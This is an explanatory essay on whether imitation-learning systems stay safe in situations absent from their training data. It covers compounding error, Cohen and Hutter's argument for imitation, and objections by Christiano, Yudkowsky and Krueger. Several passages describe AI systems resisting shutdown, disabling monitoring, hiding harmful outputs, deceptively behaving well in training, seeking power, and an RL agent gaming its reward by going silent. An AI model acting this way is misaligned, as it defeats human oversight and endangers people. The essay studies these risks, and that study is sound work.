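# Does imitating humans stay safe in situations no human has demonstrated? Compounding error as a limit on imitation-based alignment

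## What imitation learning is and where its training states come from

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. It suits tasks that are easy to show and hard to specify. For example, a programmer may find it very hard to write a formula that scores every way a robot could grasp a cup, but can pick up the cup a few hundred times while sensors record the movement. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight, navigation and video games among the uses of imitation learning.

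Imitation also interests AI safety researchers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes it among the possible ways to build agents that do what their users intend. Imitation is attractive because if a system acts as a person would, it should do nothing that the person would not do. Whether this holds depends on how the system acts in situations missing from the recordings. Imitation learning has a known weakness in such situations, because a small error can carry the system into an unfamiliar one, where it is more likely to err again.

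### A van that learned to steer

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described an early system of this type, ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while a camera filmed the road. The network received each picture, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, along with the direction the person was steering at that moment. Training adjusted the network until its output came close to the person's choice. The network then steered alone, at up to 20 miles per hour, over stretches of up to half a mile.

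The driver in this example is the *demonstrator*, the person or system whose behaviour the engineers want to copy (most papers say "expert"). The network is the *imitator*, the system they train to choose actions as the demonstrator would. Each action here is a steering direction. A *state* is the situation in which the imitator must act, including any history that matters. Here it includes where the van is, how the road bends, and perhaps what the van did a second ago. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver has a policy too, but the engineers have only samples of it, in the recordings.

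A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and the *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of actions in the run. ALVINN could process 25 images per second, so a half-mile drive at full speed has a horizon of roughly 2,250 steering decisions.

These definitions do not require the demonstrator to be a good driver. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator follow any policy and measure how far the imitator falls short of it. An imitator that perfectly copies a poor driver will drive poorly, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also points out.

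### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The simplest way to train an imitator is *behaviour cloning*:

1. The demonstrator performs the task a number of times, and the engineers store every run as a series of pairs, each consisting of a state and the action that the demonstrator took in it.
2. A learning algorithm searches for a policy that gives the recorded action when it receives the recorded state.
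3. The engineers put that policy in control and let it run.

The second step is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that also produces programs that tell cats from dogs. The state takes the place of the photograph and the action takes the place of the label. In the simplest version that Foster and colleagues give, the algorithm picks the policy that disagrees least often with the demonstrator:

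$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the imitator can represent, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of run $i$. The term in braces counts as 1 for a disagreement and 0 for a match.

Many systems instead use the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. It suits a demonstrator who does not always take the same action in the same state, because the imitator's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the demonstrator's.

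Behaviour cloning relies only on the demonstrations supplied to it, as *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) explains. The imitator therefore does not act until step 3. This means that training takes few resources and that, for example, a half-trained car does not have to drive on public roads.

### Covariate shift

In supervised learning, an error rate measured on one collection of examples carries over to new examples if both come from the same source. A program that sorts photographs can meet this condition because its answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. A steering network cannot be relied on to meet it, because if the network turns slightly too far to the left, the next picture shows the road from slightly too far to the left.

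Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this with two distributions of states. Write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $d_{\pi^*}$ for the states that occur, on average over a run, when the demonstrator acts. Write $d_{\hat{\pi}}$ for the states that occur when the imitator acts. With $\ell$ as the loss, behaviour cloning reduces the first of these quantities, while performance on the road depends on the second:

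$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s, \hat{\pi})] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat{\pi}}}[\ell(s, \hat{\pi})]$$

Both expressions use the same policy and loss, but different states. The demonstrator's driving determined which states were recorded for training, while the imitator's own actions determine which states it meets later. This difference between the training states and the later ones is called *covariate shift*.

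An ordinary test does not detect this problem. Suppose the engineers keep back a tenth of the recordings and find that the imitator agrees with the driver in 99% of the states in them. Those states also come from the driver's runs, so the 99% is a fair estimate only for the driver's states. The engineers cannot use the recordings to work out how often the two would agree in other states. Ross and colleagues assume that nobody knows exactly how the world responds to each action, in which case the only way to sample the imitator's states is to let it act.

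A policy can do very well on the held-back recordings and still fail immediately on the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as one of its inputs. In the recordings, a driver who is braking is nearly always still braking an instant later. Repeating the previous action therefore predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly, and the imitator learns to rely on it. If the car then brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes part of its next input, so it brakes again and keeps braking, whereas a human driver would have looked at the light.

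Spencer and colleagues also measure the shift as the ratio of how often the imitator visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator visits every state now and then, this ratio has an upper limit, and enough recordings will contain some guidance for every state. If the imitator reaches a state that the demonstrator never visits, the ratio is infinite, and more recordings of the same kind will never show what to do there. Mistakes then lead to states where more mistakes are likely, and this *compounding error* can make the total number of mistakes grow faster than the length of the run.

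### Text prediction as imitation

Training a language model on human writing is imitation learning of the same kind. The model learns to predict each *token*, a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the next state. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text.

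During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, regardless of what the model itself would have written. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* shows that, for a particular choice of loss, it is equivalent to behaviour cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, and compares the errors that can build up in generated text to a self-driving car slowly drifting off the road. In both cases, the shift away from the training data comes from the learner's own earlier outputs, since a model writing by itself continues text that is partly its own.

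ALVINN copied one careful driver, but a language model copies everyone whose writing is in its training data. This difference matters for safety because a model with only this training, called a *base model*, reproduces the patterns in its data indiscriminately. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists misinformation and toxic text among the results. Because people sometimes lie, a model that imitated them perfectly would sometimes lie too.

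A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They first fine-tune it on instructions paired with suitable replies, which is behaviour cloning again with a narrower set of demonstrations. They then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those that earned a high reward more probable. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. It may also come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes.

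The developers' documents confirm this for recent models. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of Claude Opus 5's text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens.

So none of the leading assistants is a pure imitator. Rewarding correct results reinforces any route to them, including routes no person would take. A safety argument based on imitation applies directly to base models and any other system trained only to imitate. It applies to today's assistants only to the extent that later training has preserved the imitated behaviour.

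### Bad performance and harm

An imitator may do its task badly, as when the van weaves in its lane or the generated program does not run. It may also do harm that the demonstrator would never do, which is the failure the safety question concerns.

Poor performance can itself cause harm, since a van that weaves far enough will hit something. Other harms require skill. Leike and colleagues list several that worry safety researchers, including an agent preventing its user from switching it off and an agent disabling its monitoring so that it can cheat unsupervised. These usually take a series of well-chosen actions, so an agent seldom does them by accident. Evidence that imitators become clumsy in unfamiliar states is therefore weak evidence that they become dangerous in this way. A high score on the task also does not establish that an imitator is safe.

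Counting disagreements does not separate the two failures, because a jerky turn and a turn into a crowd each count as one. The framework of Ross and colleagues can separate them, because it allows any cost between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. If a harmful act that the demonstrator would never commit has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the demonstrator's total cost is zero, and the imitator's expected total is the expected number of such acts in a run.

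### Three kinds of undemonstrated state

States can be missing from the recordings for different reasons, and the possible remedies differ accordingly.

*Unrecorded states* are states that a human could reach but that nobody happened to record. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but in the opposite direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because it had come to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports a similar problem with a network trained on artificial pictures of roads, which became confused at a bend sharper than any in its training set. Any driver could have supplied the missing data for the dirt road by driving it the other way for five minutes. More recordings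 and more varied ones reduce the number of unrecorded states, although rare events will always be scarce in the recordings.

*Error-induced states* are states that the imitator reaches through its own mistakes. Pomerleau's human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never showed the road as it looks from a van that has strayed towards the edge. The network would sometimes stray when it was steering and would have to find its way back. More of the same careful driving would not have supplied these views, so Pomerleau added artificially altered copies of each picture. A person could drive to the edge of the road on purpose, but it is hard to know which such states to record, because that depends on the mistakes a particular imitator makes, and these change whenever its policy changes. Interactive imitation addresses this by letting the imitator act and asking the demonstrator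 what to do in the states that result.

*Beyond-human states* are states that only abilities greater than a human's can bring about. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, as a move that no human would have recommended. It is a mild example, because a strong player could still look at the board afterwards and suggest a reply. A harder case would be an agent that has gained working access to thousands of well-protected computer systems within an hour. No recording shows a person in that position, and a person it asked for advice might not understand the position well enough to give any. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra can already, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra is not a pure imitator, though, and whether imitation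 alone could ever take a system that far is a separate question.

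## The argument that a system imitating humans is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) ask whether a very advanced system that has learned to imitate humans by supervised learning might take control of the world, leave everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction. They base their argument for imitation on the fact that no person has ever gained control over the whole of humanity.

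Cohen and Hutter give two reasons for thinking that a system trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to take control and let humanity die out. No human has ever taken such control, and very few humans who had it would accept extinction. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell from a human. But training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell from a human's, and an advanced imitator should be good at this. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to justify every step of the story very carefully.

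Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only extinction, not lesser harms such as lying, which a faithful imitator would copy. It also applies only to imitation. They regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without placing the same burdens on imitators.

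An earlier, less formal forum post, *just imitate humans*, describes how developers might build such a system. They put willing people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and audio, and record what they type. A learning algorithm then finds the most probable policy behind the typing, and the developers freeze that policy once they are satisfied. They can run many copies of it, each much faster than human thought. The post asks whether enough of these copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

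### The copycat and the exact copy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines the same idea in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it.

It is unclear what a person "would do" in the position of a machine with wheels or a robot arm. Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the machine by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the machine's own. If the user knows things that the machine's sensors do not pick up, the copycat predicts the user's commands as well as it can from the sensor readings.

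The main advantage of a copycat, according to Christiano, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them in advance. He nevertheless decided that the guarantee fails, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly has to approximate, and the closest approximation may be a bad one. A robot that cannot stack blocks as well as a person, for instance, may match the person most closely by always dropping them.

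Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the argument only when the imitation is exact. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published in 2018, he grants that such an imitation would have exactly the same alignment properties as the human it imitates. He does not grant this for a system that learns to maximise a human's approval.

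His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check whether a program solves the cube and reward a system for writing one that does. But the program may also send out mobile-phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory, and the check will not reveal this. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because its program would have only the properties the programmer would have given it.

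Yudkowsky then asks how quickly this protection weakens as the copy becomes less exact, and he does not think the answer is obvious. Christiano replies in the same text that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he does not think perfect imitation is plausible. So for any system people are likely to build, the argument has to work for an inexact copy.

### The premises

The argument for an inexact copy has four premises:

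1. In the system's place, the human would not cause the catastrophe.
2. The imitator acts much as the human would in the states that the recordings cover.
3. The imitator continues to do so in the states that it meets in use.
4. In those states, "what the human would do" has a definite answer, and the answer is safe.

If all four are true, the imitator is very unlikely to cause the catastrophe. In Leike and colleagues' version of the argument, an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour "sufficiently well" should be aligned too. They add that a useful agent must behave well in novel situations, and that learned behaviour may carry over to these less easily than a learned reward does.

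Whether the imitated human is safe depends on whom the developers record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) attributes the safety benefits of imitation to the system trying to produce only what safe humans would produce. Carefully chosen volunteers in a house might meet this condition, but some people who write on the internet are malicious, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns to imitate them too. Developers try to draw out only the benevolent behaviour, but users can often defeat this with adversarial prompts. Cohen and Hutter's argument still partly holds, because malicious people have not taken over the world either.

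Held-back recordings let developers test the second premise but, because of covariate shift, not the third.

The last premise concerns the human being imitated. Even a perfect predictor of human behaviour needs there to be a fact about what the human would do. With Christiano's remote control, there is such a fact wherever a person could sensibly take the controls, but that person's choice might still be unsafe. One reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that people may have failed to take over the world because they were unable to, rather than because they did not want to.

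### A bound on the probability of catastrophe

A short calculation shows how much the safety argument depends on how closely the imitator copies the human. Suppose a task is run twice from the same situation, once with the human at the remote controls and once with the imitator. Let $P$ be the probability distribution over trajectories when the human acts, and let $Q$ be the distribution when the imitator acts. Let $C$ be the set of trajectories that contain the catastrophe. Then $P(C)$ is the probability that the human causes it, and $Q(C)$ is the probability that the imitator does.

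The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A} \, |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

For example, if the human finishes on time in 90% of runs and the imitator in 88%, the distance is at least 0.02. It may be larger, because some other event may show a bigger difference. The catastrophe is itself one of the events that $A$ can stand for, so the difference between $Q(C)$ and $P(C)$ cannot exceed the distance. Therefore:

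$$Q(C) = P(C) + \bigl(Q(C) - P(C)\bigr) \le P(C) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The imitator's probability of causing a catastrophe is at most the human's probability plus the distance between their trajectories. This bound is small if the human is safe and the imitation is close. The trajectories are whole runs in actual use, so they include any unfamiliar states the imitator reaches. The distance can therefore be small only if the imitator seldom reaches such states or behaves much like the human in them.

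Suppose the human would cause a catastrophe in one run in a billion, and the distance is 0.01. The bound is then

$$Q(C) \le 0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001,$$

or about one in a hundred. This is ten million times the human's own probability, and nearly all of it comes from the imitation error. Replacing the human with someone who would never cause a catastrophe would lower the bound only to 0.01. To guarantee that the imitator is at most twice as dangerous as the human, the developers would need a distance of no more than one in a billion.

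Yet a distance of 0.01 would mean a very good imitation. Suppose a judge sees one trajectory, equally likely to come from the human or the imitator, and has to say which produced it. The best possible judge is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which here is 50.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The step from good imitation to safety has a gap, because an imitator can be very hard to tell from a human on average and still be unsafe. Suppose it takes over in one run in a hundred and behaves exactly like the human in the other 99. Cohen and Hutter are right that an observer could easily distinguish a takeover from human behaviour once it happened, but the observer would learn almost nothing from the other 99 runs.

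A second imitator could be at the same distance from the human and be harmless. It copies the human exactly, except that in one run in a hundred it ends its last message with a phrase the human never uses. Its probability of causing a catastrophe is still one in a billion. Developers who know only the distance cannot tell which of the two imitators they have built.

The training loss also barely distinguishes these imitators. With the logarithmic loss, each scores worse than a perfect copy by about 0.01 over a whole run, because each gives the human's usual trajectories 99% of the probability that a perfect copy would give them. In a run of 1,000 actions, that is 0.00001 per action. The loss depends on how much probability the imitator gives to what the human did, and only slightly on where the remaining probability goes, even if some of it goes to an action the human would never take. Cohen,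 Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers can typically expect only this one-sided closeness from training.

Direct testing would need a very large number of runs to show that an imitator almost never causes a catastrophe. If it caused one in every hundred runs on average, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 test runs would show none. To support a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence, the developers would need about three billion runs without a catastrophe, under conditions like those of actual use.

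### Why the bound is not a forecast

None of this makes a catastrophe likely. The bound is an upper limit, and an imitator reaches it only if nearly all of its error falls on catastrophic trajectories. Scattered mistakes rarely combine to produce a takeover, and training doesn't reward a pure imitator for concentrating its errors on harmful actions.

A reinforcement learning agent can behave differently from an imitator. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that maximises a reward while remaining within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy. They prove that, compared with the trusted policy, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its expected reward, even if the trusted policy perfectly copies a trustworthy human. If those actions are harmful, the agent shifts as much probability to them as the distance limit allows.

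They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They used the KL divergence to limit how far the agent could move from Mixtral's predictions over the whole conversation. This measure rises sharply when an improbable action becomes probable.

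The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a series of empty replies earned reward reliably. The first silences used up much of the agent's allowance, but later ones used little, because Mixtral gave further silence a high probability once the conversation had gone quiet. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who behaves like this. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the agent with the looser limit in 88.7% of cases.

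The experiment is about unhelpful teaching, which is far less serious than a takeover, but it shows that an imitator can give appreciable probability to long stretches of behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show. Cohen and colleagues say that such behaviour is still fairly unlikely when the imitator acts on its own predictions, and that the danger in their setting comes from an agent that seeks it out. Their result is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about reinforcement learning on top of imitation than about imitation alone. But it also matters for a pure imitator, because one unusual action can make a series of similar actions probable, as early silence did for later silence in the experiment.

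### Hidden goals inside an imitator

Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer suppose that an imitator could itself contain something that seeks out harmful behaviour. To predict a person who plans, a system may need the ability to plan, and Yudkowsky argues that this ability must then exist somewhere inside it. In an older argument of his, the part of the system that decides what to think about has the goal of predicting accurately, and would seize the world's resources to do so. Another objection, adapted from the work of Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, is that a part with its own goal could produce human-like outputs during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its goal once developers deploy the system. Christiano has suggested that a very thorough predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere generate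 its data, and might then copy "mistakes" that those beings had planted for their own ends.

Cohen and Hutter reply that each of these stories has at least one unjustified step. A planning routine that helps predict a person returns a plan for the problem it receives, but the system doesn't have to carry out that plan. A part that directs the system's attention has no data on its choices affecting anything beyond the current calculation, so there is no reason for it to model how they might affect the outside world. A simpler hypothesis can explain the same data without Christiano's intelligent beings.

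Cohen and Hutter's reply to deceptive alignment also relies on how training changes a network. During training, the deceptive part's only useful job is to approve the output of the part that works out what a human would do. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the deceptive part or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, and they put more trust in arguments that do not.

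Cohen and Hutter treat two other objections separately. David Krueger objects that an imitator may learn optimal planning instead of human planning. Gwern Branwen objects that a text imitator might treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that in that case the imitator would be copying a human author, and no human author can write a plan that would succeed. This reply relies on the limits of human ability as well as on human goodwill.

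Suppose that all these replies succeed, and the imitator has no goals of its own and only predicts the human as well as it can. It can still predict wrongly in a state that the recordings do not cover, because accurate prediction depends on evidence of what the human would do.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues explain why more recordings may not remove this uncertainty. They consider a *Bayesian* imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the human and weights each by how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the recordings. One hypothesis might be that the human continues to behave as usual after an event that has never happened in the recordings, and another that the human behaves as usual until that event and then does something harmful.

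Suppose the imitator initially gives the first hypothesis 1,000 times the weight of the second. Both predict the recordings equally well, so a billion further recordings without the event leave the ratio at 1,000 to 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, the imitator gives the harmful action a probability of about one in a thousand when the event happens. The true human might never take that action, and the imitator has no goal that favors it.

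Recording the event would settle the question only for that event. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come increases extremely slowly as the record grows. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that have never occurred before.

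## What counts as a close enough imitation

An imitator can go wrong even in a situation that the recordings cover well, because it may be unable to do what the human did. Training then pushes it towards the closest behaviour it can manage, which depends on how the engineers measure closeness. This problem can arise in a single choice, so it would remain even if mistakes never compounded.

### The robot that drops the blocks

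In Christiano's block-stacking example on Arbital, a person stacks the blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can succeed only by working slowly, taking 10 seconds, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

Anyone who wanted a stack of blocks would want the robot to work slowly. But the person never stacks slowly, so whenever the robot succeeds by working slowly, it departs from the person's behaviour. Christiano lists three natural measures on which the best copy is a robot that fails every time: the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviours, and how hard it is to tell them apart.

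These are the values for a robot that always fails and for one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest:

| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence of the robot from the person | 3.0 | infinite |
| Accuracy of the best possible judge after one trial | 97.5% | 97.5% |

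The divergence is infinite for the slow robot because it often does something the person would never do. On the last measure the two robots tie, so Christiano's claim is slightly too strong if the judge is perfect. The judge recognises the person by a fast success, which neither robot ever achieves. Even a tie is a problem, because it gives the engineers no reason to choose the useful robot.

Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the robot to the person, but the result is much the same. Suppose the robot can match the person's speed once in a thousand attempts. A robot that always attempts the fast version, and so fails 99.9% of the time, then has the lowest loss. Its average loss is about 6.56, compared with 6.71 for a robot that succeeds at the fast version equally often but otherwise stacks slowly and fails only 5% of the time.

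This is why Christiano gave up the guarantee that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. He added that users shouldn't even want that guarantee, because they want the robot to behave in a way they never do themselves. As a fallback, he suggested maximising either the quality of the outcome or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He thought this sensible but still wanted to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

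The engineers could also change what they measure. If they recorded only whether the stack was standing at the end, the slow robot would count as a perfect copy. But then they would have to decide in advance which details matter, and imitation was supposed to make that unnecessary. For example, they would have to decide that speed does not matter, but that how hard the robot grips a block and whether it knocks over a glass do.

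Dropped blocks do little harm, and engineers would soon notice a robot that never succeeded. The example is therefore more useful for refuting the guarantee than for predicting what imitators will do. But the same arithmetic applies when the person's rare failure is dangerous. If a pilot lands safely in 999 flights out of 1,000 and crashes in the other, and a machine can land only by a route the pilot never takes, then always crashing scores better on the first two measures in the table than landing by that route.

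### A predictor that cannot do the sum

Cohen disagrees with Christiano about how much this matters. The imitator he has in mind approximates the best possible prediction of the human's next action. He accepts that it could fail as the robot does if it had too few recordings or predicted badly. Otherwise, he argues, it will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. To him, the complaint that the robot should simply stack the blocks is a wish for safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if anyone knew how to build it.

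His reply is stronger for text than for robots. A computer can produce any keystroke a person can, so an imitator of someone typing is always physically able to copy them, but it may not be able to predict which keys they would press.

Suppose a person doing long multiplication gives the correct answer 95% of the time and writes "I don't know" the other 5%. The imitator cannot multiply but can narrow each answer down to 1,000 equally plausible numbers. To minimise the logarithmic loss, it should write "I don't know" 5% of the time and spread the other 95% evenly over the 1,000 numbers.

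Cohen is right that such an imitator does not fail permanently, as the robot does. It tries to answer as often as the person does. But about 94.9% of its replies are wrong answers, and the person never gives one. More recordings would help only if it could learn to multiply from them. So even a predictor that makes the best use of what it has learned can spend most of its time doing something its demonstrator would never do.

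### How the copy differs from the original

Yudkowsky asks how quickly an inexact copy loses its protection. The question has no single answer, and in the exchange that MIRI published, he considers copies that are inexact in different ways.

An imitation could behave exactly like Paul Christiano except for being 5 IQ points less intelligent. If the developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, Yudkowsky would consider the imitation well protected against hidden harms, such as a Rubik's Cube program that secretly sends phone signals, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano still would not write such a program.

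Another copy produces outputs that are numerically close to Christiano's. Yudkowsky expects the protection from this closeness to disappear very fast if something intelligent chooses the small differences. A 10,000-line program can differ from a safe one by a single line, the one that sends the signals.

Yudkowsky also considers a copy that passes the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. Passing the test does not protect against harms that a human judge cannot detect, and he thinks many lethal harms are of that kind.

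Developers therefore need to know what kind of errors the copy makes, which total variation distance does not measure. Cohen is more optimistic about these errors, arguing that an imitator with a somewhat inaccurate picture of human values would still be far from indifferent to human life, because indifference would be an extreme error about almost any person's values. This is plausible if the copy's errors come from ignorance, but it does not address Yudkowsky's worry about deliberate errors.

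Yudkowsky also estimates how much testing it would take to detect errors that a predictor chooses to make. He imagines a very intelligent predictor that gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance and slightly lowers the probabilities of messages a person might really send to make room for it. Each comparison with a real person's message then reduces the odds in the predictor's favour by only about one part in a million. A million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and a thousandfold reduction takes about seven million. In his example, each comparison requires a person to think for a day. If a large system contained a billion messages open to this corruption, about a thousand harmful ones would get through on average.

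Christiano's best guess is that a cleverer test could remove each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of comparisons. He doesn't give such a test in the exchange, but he thinks the mathematics is tricky but not frightening compared with the other problems.

In chess, researchers can measure a real imitator's errors. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, trained a network on about 6.1 billion positions from online games to predict the moves of players of different strengths. Its first choice matched the human's move in 55.23% of test positions, and its top five included the human's move in 90.95%. When the first choice was wrong, it was usually a reasonable alternative. But Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, because it favours the move that players of a given strength make most often, which is seldom a serious mistake. If it always played its first choice, it would therefore make fewer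 blunders than the players it copies, whereas the imitation Christiano in Yudkowsky's example is slightly duller than the real one.

An imitator's behavior also depends on how engineers turn its predictions into actions. A program can always play its most probable move, or it can choose at random according to the predicted probabilities. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players’ Moves*, studied both methods in the board game Go and found that a compromise between them came closer to the desired playing strength. They judged how human the play was by several measures, including how often the moves matched and how far each move was from the previous one on the board. Adjusting the predictions for that distance made the play more human. One trained network can therefore yield several imitators, and its prediction score does not determine which is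 the most faithful.

### Is it harder to copy a master than to beat one?

Yudkowsky thinks imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it. His example is Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program can defeat Shuusaku just by finding better moves, but to play so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference, it also has to reproduce his habits and weaknesses. Similarly, a person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

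Yudkowsky infers that a machine able to pass a strict Turing test would probably be more intelligent than any human, since it would need all the human abilities on top of its own. This creates two difficulties for making AI safe by exact imitation. Other developers could build a dangerous system before anyone could build the exact copy. The system that produced the copy would also be extremely powerful, so its developers would need some other reason to trust it.

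Christiano agrees that exact imitation is the harder task, and says his scheme does not rely on it for that reason. He wants to train imperfect copies, which would make many mistakes but not work towards harmful ends. A more intelligent overseer, with some access to the copy's internal workings, would check its actions for harmful side effects. Other techniques would search for situations where the copy was likely to behave badly. Christiano says he would largely give up hope for the approach if either part proved impossible. The safety of his scheme therefore depends on the overseer and the search, and only partly on the copy's resemblance to a human.

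Recent chess programs seem at first to confirm Yudkowsky's claim. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the same network design to play chess and to predict human moves. The design helped the chess engine Leela Chess Zero win tournaments against Stockfish, which many consider the strongest chess program. But when trained to predict human moves, the largest version matched only 57.1% of them, compared with 55.4% for a version with about a sixteenth as many parameters.

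The two results are hard to compare because nobody knows what match rate a perfect predictor would reach. If a player in a given position chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect predictor can name the right move only 60% of the time. A perfect copy that chose at random with the player's own probabilities would match the player only 52% of the time. So 57.1% could be close to the limit or well below it.

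KataGo is an open-source program for Go, the game Shuusaku played, and its developers have trained a network to imitate people. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set the network to play like an amateur of a chosen rank or like professionals of a chosen year, going back to 1800. This covers Shuusaku's lifetime, but playing like the professionals of 1850 is easier than playing like one of them in particular. In a closer test of Yudkowsky's claim, experts would see unlabelled games by Shuusaku and by a program trained on his games, and try to identify which were his.

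Cohen accepts that a program can master chess with far less data than it would need to imitate a player, because it doesn't have to model people to win. He doubts that the same is true of taking control of the world. An agent attempting that would have to predict how people would respond to its plans and what would make them suspicious, which he thinks is about as difficult as imitating them. The counter-argument is that such an agent could ignore every human habit that didn't affect its plans, while a faithful imitation would have to reproduce those too. Evidence from board games doesn't settle this disagreement, because Cohen already accepts that imitation is harder there.

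### Planning without the human limits

A copy could also differ from a person in a way that has a short description but large effects. Krueger's worry about optimal planning in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) is an example. People make many of their decisions by planning, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn to plan too. But it is unlikely to learn to plan in exactly the same way, and a slightly different way might be dangerous.

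In his example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, or cares about a result only up to some limit, and the imitator learns the planning but not the limit. Someone who wants to finish a report by Friday has little use for more power after Friday. A planner with no deadline could benefit from gathering resources and stopping anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal over a long enough period.

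Krueger lists reasons to doubt his own argument. Mistakes in copying a human might turn out to be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the imitator to types of model that cannot plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

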